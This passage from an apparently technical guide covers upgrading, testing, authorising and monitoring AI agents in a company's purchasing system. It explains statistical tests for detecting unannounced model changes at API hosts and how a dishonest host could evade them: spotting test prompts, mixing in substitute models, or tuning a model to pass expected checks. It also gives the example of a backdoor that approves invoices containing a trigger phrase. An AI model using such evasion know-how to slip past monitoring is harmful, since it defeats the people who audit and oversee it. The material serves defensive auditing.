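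The return to the old version also has to work when the monitoring breaks. Qin and colleagues deliberately crashed the monitoring in 50 tests, and the old version came back every time. When they removed the code that handles such crashes, in all 50 tests the new version stayed active after its trial had ended. The buyer should test its own switch the same way before needing it.

If the buyer places 100 orders a month and gives the new version a fifth of them for two weeks, the new version handles about ten. A version that fails on 5% of orders has a 60% chance of completing ten without a mistake, so this step can't measure the failure rate. Its purpose is to expose faults that only appear when actions have effects, such as a payment in cents instead of euros. The buyer should pick the ten orders at random, since an employee would tend to pick easy ones.

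### The decision

In the example with 1,000 cases, the September snapshot passes on its average but fails on cost, because its new mistakes would cost €10,000 and its corrections would save only €1,400. If most of the 50 flips are orders with unusual units, such as filters by the metre, the buyer can accept the new version for everything else and send those orders to an employee. If the snapshot lets through forged invoices that the March version stopped, the buyer should reject it outright.

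If the buyer rejects the new version, it still can't keep the March snapshot forever. It may have to switch to another vendor's model or go back to placing orders by hand for a while, which is another reason to start testing early. If it accepts the new version, it should keep the old one ready for as long as A offers it.

The buyer should also save the agent's memory before the switch. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment by Goyal and Ray in which notes in a fixed format worked reliably after a model upgrade. With compressed notes in ordinary language, accuracy shifted by 9 to 13 points, depending on the direction of the move. So if the buyer has to go back to the March snapshot, notes written by the September one may mislead it.

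### Whether the permission carries over

The buyer now has evidence about the September snapshot, but D still attaches the €2,000 limit to the agent's name. Researchers disagree about what should happen to a permission when the model behind the name changes.

Qin and colleagues want a robot to keep its identity when its skills are updated. In *ICAN-DEPLOY*, that identity is a hash of the robot's instructions, policies, persona, runtime version and skill names, but not the skills' version numbers. A robot can therefore move from version 1.0.0 of "grasp" to version 1.1.0 and keep both its identity and its safety certificate. In 100 updates of a simulated robot arm, the hash never changed. When the researchers included version numbers in the hash, every update produced three different identities.

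Their main argument is that if every update required a new identity, a fleet of a million self-driving vehicles with weekly updates would need a million new identities a week. Certifiers, insurers and regulators would have to process each one. This matters much less to a buyer with one coordinating agent and two upgrades a year, although a stable name does help the buyer follow a year of payments through D's log.

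If the buyer treated A's model as one of these skills, the €2,000 limit would stay in force through both the upgrade and a rollback without any paperwork. The tests before the switch would be the only protection. Qin and colleagues accept that a stable identity doesn't mean stable behaviour, and give the example of a new version of "grasp" that uses more force. They also raise the objection that their result is true by construction, because they chose what to put in the hash.

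Another approach is to require re-attestation after every material change. Whenever A retrained or upgraded its model, it would report the change, and the agent's credential would stop working until the buyer had fresh signed evidence of what was running. The buyer could use that pause to require a new test after an upgrade. If A rolled back to the version tested in March, the evidence would match that test again, so the old limit could return quickly.

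The problem with the word "material" is that A would decide what counts. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to have a subtle effect, and might not have reported it. In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) object that constant re-attestation keeps the evidence current but leaves no lasting identity to hold responsible. They would let an agent learn and update within fixed boundaries, and require the operator's signature for wider authority or a new model supplier. Under their rule, the buyer would have to sign for a move from A to another vendor, but apparently not for a new snapshot from A. That is too lenient for an agent that spends money. They disclose that they built the system they use as their example.

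*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) ties consent, meaning an agent's acceptance of another service's terms, to a hash of the agent's model name, tools and reasoning settings, including its system prompt and temperature. For example, C's terms might forbid customers to pass its prices to competitors, and the coordinating agent would have to record that it understood this rule before using C's sales agent. A different model might interpret the rule differently, so a changed hash would block further calls until the agent consented again. Both an upgrade and a rollback would require this. Renewing consent is automatic and could take seconds, but it shows only that the new version has processed the terms, not that it buys filters well.

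The hash also tracks the wrong changes, since correcting a typo in the system prompt alters it but moving an alias does not. C also has to trust the buyer to report the hash correctly because, as Kadaboina acknowledges, the service that receives it can't verify it.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) takes the strictest position. It treats every new generation of an agent that rewrites or copies itself as a new principal (a separate holder of authority). The old generation loses its authority in the same transaction that activates the new one, so a crash can't leave both able to pay. Someone independent of the new generation must approve it, and it receives at most what is left of the old one's budget.

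Suppose the coordinating agent may spend €4,000 a week. By Wednesday the March version has spent €2,500, so the September version receives the remaining €1,500. It spends €600, makes a bad mistake, and the buyer goes back to the March version. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, the restored version is a third principal with the remaining €900, even though its files are identical to the original March version's. If the buyer had restored the old permission instead, the agent could have spent another €4,000.

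The same rule matters while both versions handle real orders. If each gets the full weekly limit, the buyer's exposure doubles to €8,000. Zhu and Wang would divide the budget, for example into €3,600 and €400. But their prototype doesn't let two active versions hold the same kind of permission, so the buyer would have to split the work by supplier or type of order instead. The prototype made the right decision in all 64 replays of 32 prepared cases, but it doesn't verify signatures. The guarantees also hold only if every payment goes through the service that checks payments.

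| Approach | The September snapshot takes over | The buyer goes back to March |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identity | The limit stays in force | The limit stays in force |
| Re-attestation | The limit lapses until there is new evidence | The limit returns when evidence confirms the March snapshot |
| Consent tied to a hash | The agent must accept other services' terms again | The agent must accept them once more |
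| New principal | A new holder gets the unspent budget | Another new holder gets what is then left |

The buyer can keep the agent's name, so that the logs stay continuous, and tie the €2,000 limit to a snapshot. A new snapshot gets the limit for an untested component until it passes the six steps. D keeps a single running total for the name, so that upgrades and rollbacks don't refill the budget. If the buyer goes back to the March snapshot, the old limit can return at once, provided that the agent's instructions and memory match those used in the March test.

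### Changes approved in advance

Repeating the whole approval for every snapshot takes up the purchasing manager's time, and much of the decision will be the same each time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can avoid similar repetition for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before significantly changing a device's software. Under a law from December 2022, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another application.

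The FDA's final guidance for devices that use AI, from December 2024, asks that a plan for changing the device's software have three parts. The buyer could write a short version of such a plan for its coordinating agent.

| Part of the plan | What a device manufacturer provides | What the buyer could write |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make | Moves to a newer dated snapshot of A's model, with no new tools and no higher limit |
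| Modification protocol | How it will develop, test and introduce each change, and which results it will accept | The six steps, the number of cases, the largest tolerable fall and the conditions for going back |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | The cost of likely new mistakes, and the most the agent could lose in a week |

For example, a manufacturer might get advance approval to retrain a heart monitor to give fewer false alarms, provided it still detects as many real emergencies. The approval wouldn't cover a retrained version that fails that test. It also wouldn't cover a new medical use, which would need a new application.

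In the purchasing system, the manager could approve the plan once. An engineer could then move the agent to a new snapshot whenever the results met the conditions, and would ask the manager only when they didn't. This would also make it harder to relax the conditions after a disappointing test, because someone would have to change the plan openly.

The comparison with medical devices is imperfect because a manufacturer makes its own changes and can describe them, whereas the buyer doesn't know what A has altered between two snapshots. The buyer's plan therefore has to rely almost entirely on test results, and it should cover fewer kinds of change than a manufacturer's plan could. The plan also covers only changes that the buyer starts. If A alters the model behind a fixed name, nobody at the buyer will know to run the six steps.

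## Detecting unannounced changes from outside

The buyer can't inspect A's machines, but it can look for unannounced changes by sending A's model the same questions at regular intervals and comparing the answers.

Detecting an unannounced change is a statistical problem because even an unchanged model answers the same question in different ways. The buyer therefore compares the distribution of answers in a stored baseline, P, with the distribution of today's answers, Q. A test assumes that P = Q and rejects this assumption only if the two sets of answers differ more than chance would normally allow. Researchers often set the false alarm rate at 5%. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real change.

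The baseline can be answers the buyer collected from the same service in March, or fresh answers from a trusted copy of the model. For the document-reading agent, the buyer can make a trusted copy by running the laboratory's published weights on rented chips. The buyer has no copy of A's model, so it can find out whether A's service still behaves as it did in March, but not whether A was running the right model then.

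### Drift and substitution

Ristea and Mavroudis distinguish two kinds of change that an outside test might look for. In a substitution, the host answers with a different model from the one it names. In drift, the configuration behind a name changes while the vendor still regards it as the same model.

A method that detects substitution well may be useless for detecting drift. Ristea and Mavroudis cite LLMmap, a tool that tells 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy after asking eight questions. Such methods average out the small differences within one version, so they can confirm that a service runs a certain GPT-4o snapshot but not that it runs the same configuration as last month. A drift test has to react to small differences, so it may also react to routine server changes. OpenAI returned 129 different configuration codes for its August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o in two months,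 too many for an alarm on each to be useful.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test that needs only the text of the answers. It has four steps:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect ten answers to each from the baseline and ten from the service under test.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same word or character.
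3. Average these counts for pairs within the baseline (W₁), pairs within the new answers (W₂) and mixed pairs (B), and calculate D = W₁ + W₂ − 2B.
4. Shuffle the labels "old" and "new" at random, recalculate D, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D as large as the real one, reject the assumption that nothing has changed.

Suppose two old answers match at 20 positions on average, two new answers also match at 20, and an old and a new answer match at only 17. Then D = 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. If the model hasn't changed, mixed pairs should match at about as many positions as the others, so D should be close to zero.

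Gao and colleagues tried this on five open-weight models by having them continue short passages from Wikipedia. The test detected compressed or watermarked versions with a median power of 77.4%. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a host adds to text so that it can recognise the text later. The test distinguished almost every pair of different models every time, though its power fell to about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family. It was much less able to distinguish 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

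A single audit cost less than $1, but Chauvin and colleagues estimate that sampling every hour at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $146 a year per service.

### Reading the probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues reduced this cost to $0.14 a year by using log probabilities. Some hosts return the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next words, so one response contains up to 20 numbers as well as the word itself.

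One method sends the single letter "x", asks for one word of output, and records the log probabilities of the possible words. It collects ten responses from the baseline and ten from the current service, averages each word's log probability within each set, and then averages the absolute differences between the sets. Suppose one word's probability falls from 60% to 50% and another's rises from 30% to 40%. Their log probabilities change by 0.18 and 0.29, so the average difference is about 0.24. Repeatedly shuffling the labels that mark which set each response came from shows how often chance would produce a difference that large.

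Chauvin and colleagues tested the accuracy of each method on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, made by training the models a little further, deleting some of their weights, or adding random noise. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Their method had an AUC of 0.915, and Gao and colleagues' test had 0.670. A third method, which used 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, had 0.878, but hourly sampling with it would have cost $332 a year.

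The log-probability method could detect a single step of further training. All the methods had difficulty with adapters. In one model, a step of adapter training changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary training.

The main problem with this method is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI returned up to 20 per word and Anthropic returned none.

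### Questions on the border

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents B3IT, a method that needs no log probabilities. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely first word of the model's response.

The probability of the first of two words depends on the gap g between their scores and on the temperature T:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

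If the words are tied, g = 0 and each appears in half the answers. If a small change to the model then shifts the gap by 0.2 at T = 0.1, p rises from 50% to 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 88%. By the sample-size formula for comparing two versions on separate cases, about 20 answers before the change and 20 after it give an 80% chance of detecting the change.

At T = 1, the same shift moves the split only to 55:45, and the buyer would need almost 1,600 answers on each side to detect it. A low temperature therefore makes the shift much easier to detect, but only if the words are tied. On a clear-cut question, where the first word leads by 3 points, the second appears about once in ten trillion answers at T = 0.1. A shift of 0.2 might raise that to once in 1.4 trillion, a change nobody could detect.

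The paper derives a general measure of how easy a change is to detect. For two words and a shift of δ in their gap, it comes to

signal = p(1 − p) × δ² / T²

Lowering the temperature makes T² smaller, which raises the signal. Unless the words are tied, it also pushes p towards 0 or 1, which lowers p(1 − p) even faster. As T approaches zero, the signal grows without limit for tied words and falls to zero for all others. In the example, the signal for tied words is 0.01 at T = 1 and 1 at T = 0.1.

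Exact ties between two words' scores should be extremely rare in theory, but computers store scores with limited precision, so close scores often round to the same number. Small fluctuations in the arithmetic can also change which word scores higher, so a border input can produce either word on different runs, even at temperature zero.

The method works as follows:

1. Send many one-word prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, and keep those that produce more than one answer. An exact tie between two words has a 75% chance of showing up in three tries.
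2. Pick five of these prompts and collect 50 answers to each as a baseline.
3. For each test, send each prompt three more times and compare the answers with the baseline.

After even a small change, one of the tied words usually comes up every time. Three identical answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a change, since an unchanged tie produces them a quarter of the time. If the five prompts are independent, unchanged ties will produce three identical answers to every prompt in only about one test in a thousand.

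With hourly tests costing $2.20 a year, this method had an AUC of 0.9 on an extended set of altered models. The best other text-only method scored 0.61 at the same price. Chauvin led both this paper and the one on log probabilities, and the same group built the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be useful.

The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial services. They also monitored 53 services once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, from 29 January 2026, when the host redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. A customer that didn't read the changelog would have missed the change.

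Some reasoning models hide the start of their output, so the method can't see the first word. Border inputs also rarely carry over between models, so the buyer has to search again after a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every service. The buyer can also check the results as often as it likes. An ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms in a year of hourly checks on one unchanged model. This system instead accumulates evidence like a gambler who starts with €1 and bets on a change at fair odds. If nothing has changed, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of reaching €20, however many bets they make.

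### Checking against a trusted copy

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test hosts of open-weight models. The test sends the host prompts that look like ordinary traffic, and it sends each prompt only once.

For each of 100 prompts, the buyer gets one answer from the host and 100 from its own trusted copy of the model. It scores each answer by how unlikely its words are according to that copy. The most likely next word has rank 1, and the third most likely has rank 3. An answer's score is the average natural logarithm of its words' ranks. For example, an answer with the ranks 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores 0.27.

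Next, the buyer finds where the host's answer falls among the 100 local ones. If the host runs the same model, every position is equally likely, so about ten of the 100 host answers should fall in each tenth of the range. If the host runs something else, its answers may cluster at one end. The standard Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the positions are from an even spread.

The host receives only 100 short requests, but the buyer has to generate 10,000 answers itself. One graphics card was enough for the models in the paper, which had at most 11 billion parameters. The buyer's 70-billion-parameter model would need several rented chips.

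Zhu and colleagues also considered hosts that substitute another model for only some requests. They averaged their test's power over every share of substituted requests from 0% to 100%. For 4-bit copies of three models, the averages were 0.39, 0.59 and 0.64, all higher than for Gao and colleagues' test. Neither test worked well for 8-bit copies, where the best average was 0.16. Hidden instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules were much easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90.

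| Method | What the buyer needs | Cost | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text of the answers | Under $1 per audit, or $146 a year for hourly sampling | 77.4% median power for compressed or watermarked models; AUC 0.67 for smaller changes |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one word | $0.14 a year for hourly sampling | AUC 0.915 |
| B3IT | First word of the answer, and control of the temperature | $2.20 a year for hourly tests | AUC 0.9 |
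| Rank-based uniformity test | Open weights and a machine to run them | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers | Average power 0.39–0.64 for 4-bit copies, 0.05–0.13 for 8-bit copies |

The figures in the last column come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the four methods. For A's model, B3IT is probably the best choice if A allows a low temperature and shows the first word. For the document-reading model, the buyer could run the rank-based test a few times a year and also track log probabilities if B returns them.

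### A survey of 189 services

Chauvin and colleagues applied log-probability tracking to 189 services from ten providers. They sent each one the letter "x" every hour for more than four months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million responses.

No one could tell them when a service had really changed, so they set a very strict threshold. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 responses with the previous 24. They reported a change only if the difference was both at least 12 standard deviations above the service's recent average and greater than 1.0. A difference of 1.0 means the probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, far more than in the example above.

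They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per service per year | Services | Combined years of observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
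| OpenAI | 0 | 0.0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0.0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had three in 11.3 years of observation, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, or about one per service per year. A hosted open-weight model can change even though anyone can download the same file, because each host chooses its own precision and serving software and can switch them at any time.

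In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about the changes they had found by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Neither confirmed a particular change, so the 37 detected changes are strong statistical signals with unknown causes. Two of them appeared on both the free and the paid version of a model, so the number of separate events may be slightly smaller.

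The survey probably missed many small changes because its threshold was high. It could also have missed faults that affect few requests. If a host sends 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, as Anthropic did at first in August 2025, a set of 24 responses has an 18% chance of including at least one affected response.

Many of OpenAI's configuration codes may correspond to differences that customers would never notice. The survey found no change in the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o between June and December 2025, but Ristea and Mavroudis saw 129 codes under the same name the following spring. The periods don't overlap, so these findings don't prove that the differences are unnoticeable.

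### Hosts that serve the same model

A buyer that hasn't yet chosen a host can use the same tests to compare several. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran them on 31 Llama services from nine hosts. They compared the answers with those from Meta's published weights at both 32 and 16 bits, and flagged a service only if it differed from both.

They flagged 11 of the 31 services: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Every service they tested at Anyscale, Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and says that no host saw the results before publication.

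Some differences were as large as those between unrelated models. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its answers were unusually repetitive, and three continuations of the same passage all named the same publisher and year. A host running the right weights could produce the same effect by handling the temperature setting incorrectly, so the difference doesn't mean Perplexity had swapped the model.

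The tests can also flag trivial differences. Zhu and colleagues compared hosts using their own test and an earlier one by Gao and colleagues. Gao's test rejected Hugging Face's version of a Mistral model in every trial, while Zhu's rejected it in only 19%. Gao's test rejected it so often because a space was missing at the start of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, that test's rejection rate fell to 21%. Both tests flagged a small Llama model hosted by Nebius and by Novita in at least 94% of trials.

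Moonshot AI, which develops the open-weight Kimi models, checks other hosts because customers tend to choose hosts by speed and price and may overlook differences in accuracy, according to its *K2 Vendor Verifier*. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the verifier sends a host the same conversations that Moonshot has already run on its own service, along with descriptions of the tools the model may use. It then compares when the model uses a tool and whether it fills in the tool's fields correctly.

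In Moonshot AI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking on 15 November 2025, its standard service made 1,958 tool calls, its faster "Turbo" service made 1,984, and Fireworks made 1,703. All of the calls had the correct format, so a format check alone would have missed that Fireworks made 13% fewer calls than Moonshot's standard service. In the purchasing system, a coordinating agent that behaved this way might describe an order without placing it. The totals don't show which service made better decisions, though, since not every call is necessary.

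Honest hosts can also do badly on such tests. In an earlier round of the verifier, Moonshot's service made 1,286 tool calls with no format errors. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post from the project behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports that tool calling was "broken" in a first run of the same published weights on vLLM. A hash of the model file would have matched on both systems.

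Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a wider set of checks. One uses competition mathematics to produce very long answers, because some memory faults and losses from lower precision don't appear in short ones. Moonshot gives hosts early access to test new models and plans to maintain a public leaderboard. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it competes with the hosts it grades, but customers can at least repeat the tool-calling test using its published prompts and code.

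The same comparison can work for closed models bought through a reseller, because the vendor's own service can supply the baseline. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' test on three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. At one, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's on both a mathematics test and a science test. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a cheap test for such resellers that also estimates what share of requests a substitute model answers.

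### What an alarm doesn't show

A detected change may be harmless, or even an improvement. In the 189-service survey, one model on Chutes began returning different words with exactly the same probabilities, probably because of a superficial change in how the host converted the model's output into text. The four methods can't distinguish a new model from new server software. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using theirs to decide when to run more thorough tests.

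The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues audited services on programming tasks and found that the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. An alarm about A's model is therefore a reason for the buyer to replay its old orders again, but it doesn't show that the agent has got worse at buying filters.

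The tests can also miss important changes. If A retrains its model, the effects are usually widespread. Gao and colleagues found that training a model on programming tasks also changed how it continued Wikipedia passages. But if A adds a filter that acts only on orders for laboratory supplies, the answer to "x" will stay the same. The log-probability method and B3IT can also miss changes that affect only later words, such as a setting that makes the model stop sooner.

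A clean test result can't show that a model is safe. Suppose someone alters a model so that it approves any invoice containing a certain phrase, and its other answers barely change. A test would have to include that phrase to be sure of finding the problem.

### When a host hides the change

Few real customers send the letter "x" every hour, so a dishonest host could easily spot that test and pass it to the right model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that a host that did this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would. This may deter a large company more than an anonymous reseller. A host can also make the test harder without cheating. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-word requests there.

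A host can also hide a substitution by mixing models at random. If it replaces a share q of its answers, the expected distance that Gao and colleagues' test measures shrinks to q² times its full value. At q = 20%, only 4% of that distance remains. Cai and colleagues found that when a host sent 20% of requests to an 8-bit copy, the test did no better than chance. Mixing also saves the host less. If the substitute costs half as much to run, using it for 20% of requests cuts computing costs by only 10%.

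An 8-bit copy of a model may escape tests that look only at the output, even when it answers every request. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four models, and none could tell an original from its 8-bit copy with more than 52% accuracy. Similar classifiers can tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Standard benchmarks did not help either. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%.

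Simpler checks also failed. When Cai and colleagues told three models in a hidden instruction that they were Llama, most of the models' answers about their identity matched the instruction. Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either, because the researchers never got an exact match between a commercial service and their own copy in 100 queries, even with randomness switched off.

A change this hard to detect may not matter much on ordinary tasks, where the scores are almost the same, but the buyer still has reason to worry about blurred invoices. Log probabilities reveal such changes much better, but B could stop returning them or return genuine ones only when it suspects a test.

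Ristea and Mavroudis describe a harder case, in which a vendor changes its model and tunes the new one to give the old answers to the questions it expects from a tester. If the vendor knows those questions, repeating them won't expose the change, no matter how many times the tester does it. Hardware attestation doesn't have this weakness, but it needs the vendor's cooperation.

The buyer can make its tests harder to recognise. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend making them resemble normal traffic and sending them from varied accounts and locations. The rank-based test suits this because it uses each question only once, though Zhu and colleagues haven't tried it against a host that knows how it works. For the document-reading agent, the buyer could mix a few old invoices into each day's new ones, keep the selection secret and change it regularly. B would then have to guess which invoices were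 tests, and the cheaper model would read any it missed.

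## Monitoring the whole system and acting on an alarm

The buyer has to monitor whole orders even if it tests every component regularly. Suppose an order goes through five components, each of which succeeds 99% of the time. If failures are independent, 0.99⁵ = 95.1% of orders succeed. If one component's success rate falls to 95%, the figure drops to 0.99⁴ × 0.95 = 91.3%, so failed orders rise from 4.9% to 8.7% even though the other four components haven't changed.

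Component tests alone don't give the buyer the system's true failure rate, because failures are rarely independent. If each of the five steps fails on 1% of orders, the system fails on 1% of orders when all the steps fail on the same illegible scans, and on 5% when no two steps fail on the same order.

Improving a component can also spoil orders, as in the example of the decimal comma. Suppose the old document-reading model ignored the words "price per 100" on quotations, so the buyer wrote code to divide those prices by 100. If a better model does the division itself, the buyer's code divides again and the price comes out 100 times too low, even though each component would pass its own test.

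In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), people who build software-engineering agents also report that a vendor's update can make such workarounds for the old model's weaknesses unnecessary. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) lists changes to protocols such as MCP and A2A as another source of mismatch between components.

### What to record for each action

When an order goes wrong, someone has to reconstruct what each component received and did. For the payment step of one order, the buyer might record this:

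| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Order and step | Order 4127, step 4 |
| Agent and version | Coordinating agent, March snapshot, hashes of its instructions and memory |
| Delegator | The employee who approved the order |
| Permission used | Token number, €2,000 limit, expiry at 10:15 |
| Complete input | The technician's request, the summary of C's quotation, C's messages |
| Output | Instruction to pay C €1,640 |
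| Decision | D authorised the payment |
| Result | D paid at 10:06 |

An agent's complete input takes up the most space in a log, and many logs leave it out. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much including it helps to trace failures. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. A language model given only the agents' outputs identified the right agent in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. When it was given the inputs and a description of the system as well, those figures rose to 66% and 30%.

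The decision and the result need separate fields because they can differ. If someone presents a single-use approval twice, as in an example from Reece, it is still genuine the second time, but D must refuse it. A log with one field for both might record the second attempt as an invalid approval and lead an investigator to look for a forgery. If D's connection fails halfway through a payment, the result is unknown, and before trying again the buyer should find out whether the money left.

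Even a complete log covers only actions taken through the system it records. If the coordinating agent can also reach an employee's saved login, it could use that login to pay, and the token records would show nothing unusual.

These records contain prices and bank details, so the buyer should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in NIST workshops raised the same conflict between monitoring and privacy.

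### Orders that test the whole chain

The buyer should also keep a fixed set of test orders and run each one from the technician's request to the payment, with the real components and a test account at D. A small set could include:

- a routine reorder of forty filters
- an invoice with a decimal comma
- a price per 100 pieces
- two payments that are each below €2,000 but together exceed the order's limit
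- an invoice with a new bank account, which should wait for an employee
- a forged invoice, which the system should refuse

The last three matter because a system can fail by completing an order it should have stopped. C's sales agent can take part if C offers a test mode. If C doesn't, the buyer can place a small real order each week.

Tests of whole orders are slow to detect a gradual decline. By the sample-size formula for comparing two versions, the buyer needs about 280 runs before and 280 after to detect a fall in one step's success rate from 99% to 95%. Detecting the same fault from the success rate of whole orders takes about 670 runs before and 670 after, because the other four steps also cause failures. But a mismatch such as the double division spoils every order of its type, so one run of that type is enough to detect it. The buyer therefore needs to test both single steps and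 whole orders, and the set of whole orders can be small if it covers many types.

The more the buyer could lose between runs, the more often it should run the set. If a fault spoils 5% of orders, ten test orders a day have a 40% chance of hitting it each day, so finding it takes about two and a half days on average. The buyer should spread the orders over the day, since some faults last only a few hours, and run the whole set again after any announced change.

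An announced change also makes old monitoring data unreliable. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that a company suspend an agent as soon as its model version changes, discard the old baseline, and reinstate the agent only after it passes new tests and the company builds a new baseline. Otherwise the monitor may raise false alarms or, worse, appear to cover a model it no longer fits. Suspension is probably excessive for an agent that drafts replies to technicians.

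### Finding the source of a fault

The place where an error becomes visible may not be the best place to fix it. Suppose the document-reading agent misreads a price, and the coordinating agent fails to compare it with the quotation, as its job requires. Chen and colleagues would attribute the failure to the coordinating agent, because the order could still have succeeded until it missed the check. The buyer may want to repair both agents.

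Automated tracing can suggest where to look, but it usually picks the wrong step. It identified the exact step in 30% of cases, and re-running the system from the suspected step raised that only to 33%. In both tests, the investigating model had the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy from records alone fell to 59% for the agent and 26% for the step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a newer method that beat earlier ones at finding the step, but all the methods tested in the paper were still markedly better at finding the agent.

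Restoring components one at a time gives firmer evidence. Suppose that in one week B updated the document-reading model, an employee edited the coordinating agent's instructions, and D released a new payment tool. The buyer runs 100 saved orders through different combinations:

| Configuration | Failed orders |
|---|---|
| All three old | 2 |
| All three new | 30 |
| New, except the old document-reading model | 2 |
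| New, except the old instructions | 30 |
| New, except the old payment tool | 2 |

The fault appears only when the new document-reading model is used with the new payment tool. The instructions do not cause it. Restoring the old version of either the model or the tool removes the fault, but this does not show that both are defective. When the buyer starts from the old system and adds one new component at a time, it finds two failures every time. The cause is again the decimal comma, which the new model keeps and the new tool deletes. The old tool read the comma correctly, and the old model never produced one.

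The reverse can also happen. If the new model and the new instructions each make the agent drop delivery dates, reverting only one of them won't fix the problem, and the buyer might wrongly conclude that neither is at fault. Adding each one separately to the old system would show that both are. The buyer should therefore test each change both ways, by reverting it alone in the new system and adding it alone to the old one. For three changes, this takes six configurations, plus the all-old and all-new systems. Those eight cover every possible combination of three changes, but ten changes have 1,024 combinations, so the buyer would test them all only if the shorter method gave no clear answer.

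If 40 components have changed and only one is at fault, the buyer can save time by restoring half of them, then half of the remaining candidates, until only one is left. This takes at most six rounds. The method can fail when two changes cause the fault together, because restoring either half may then remove the fault.

The buyer can't restore some components to an earlier version. A may have changed its model without notice, and C won't reinstall an old sales agent for the buyer. For a step that works in one direction, such as reading an invoice, the buyer can substitute the old component's saved outputs. If the coordinating agent handles the saved March summaries correctly and today's badly, the document-reading agent has probably changed. Saved outputs don't work for a negotiation, because each message depends on the last.

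### Too many alarms

Suppose a larger company tests 40 components every hour, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. That makes 960 tests and about 9.6 false alarms a day. If the tests are independent, the company would have a day without a false alarm about once every 42 years.

Real changes are much rarer than false alarms. In the survey by Chauvin and colleagues, a hosted model had 0.86 suspected changes a year, or about 34 a year for 40 components. The company would also get about 3,500 false alarms a year, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real, and its staff would soon stop checking them. Tomašev and colleagues warn of this alarm fatigue among people who supervise agents.

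The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To have at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in a day, the company would set each test's error rate at 0.05 / 960, or about 0.005%. Each test would then need just over twice as many questions to detect the same change as reliably as before.

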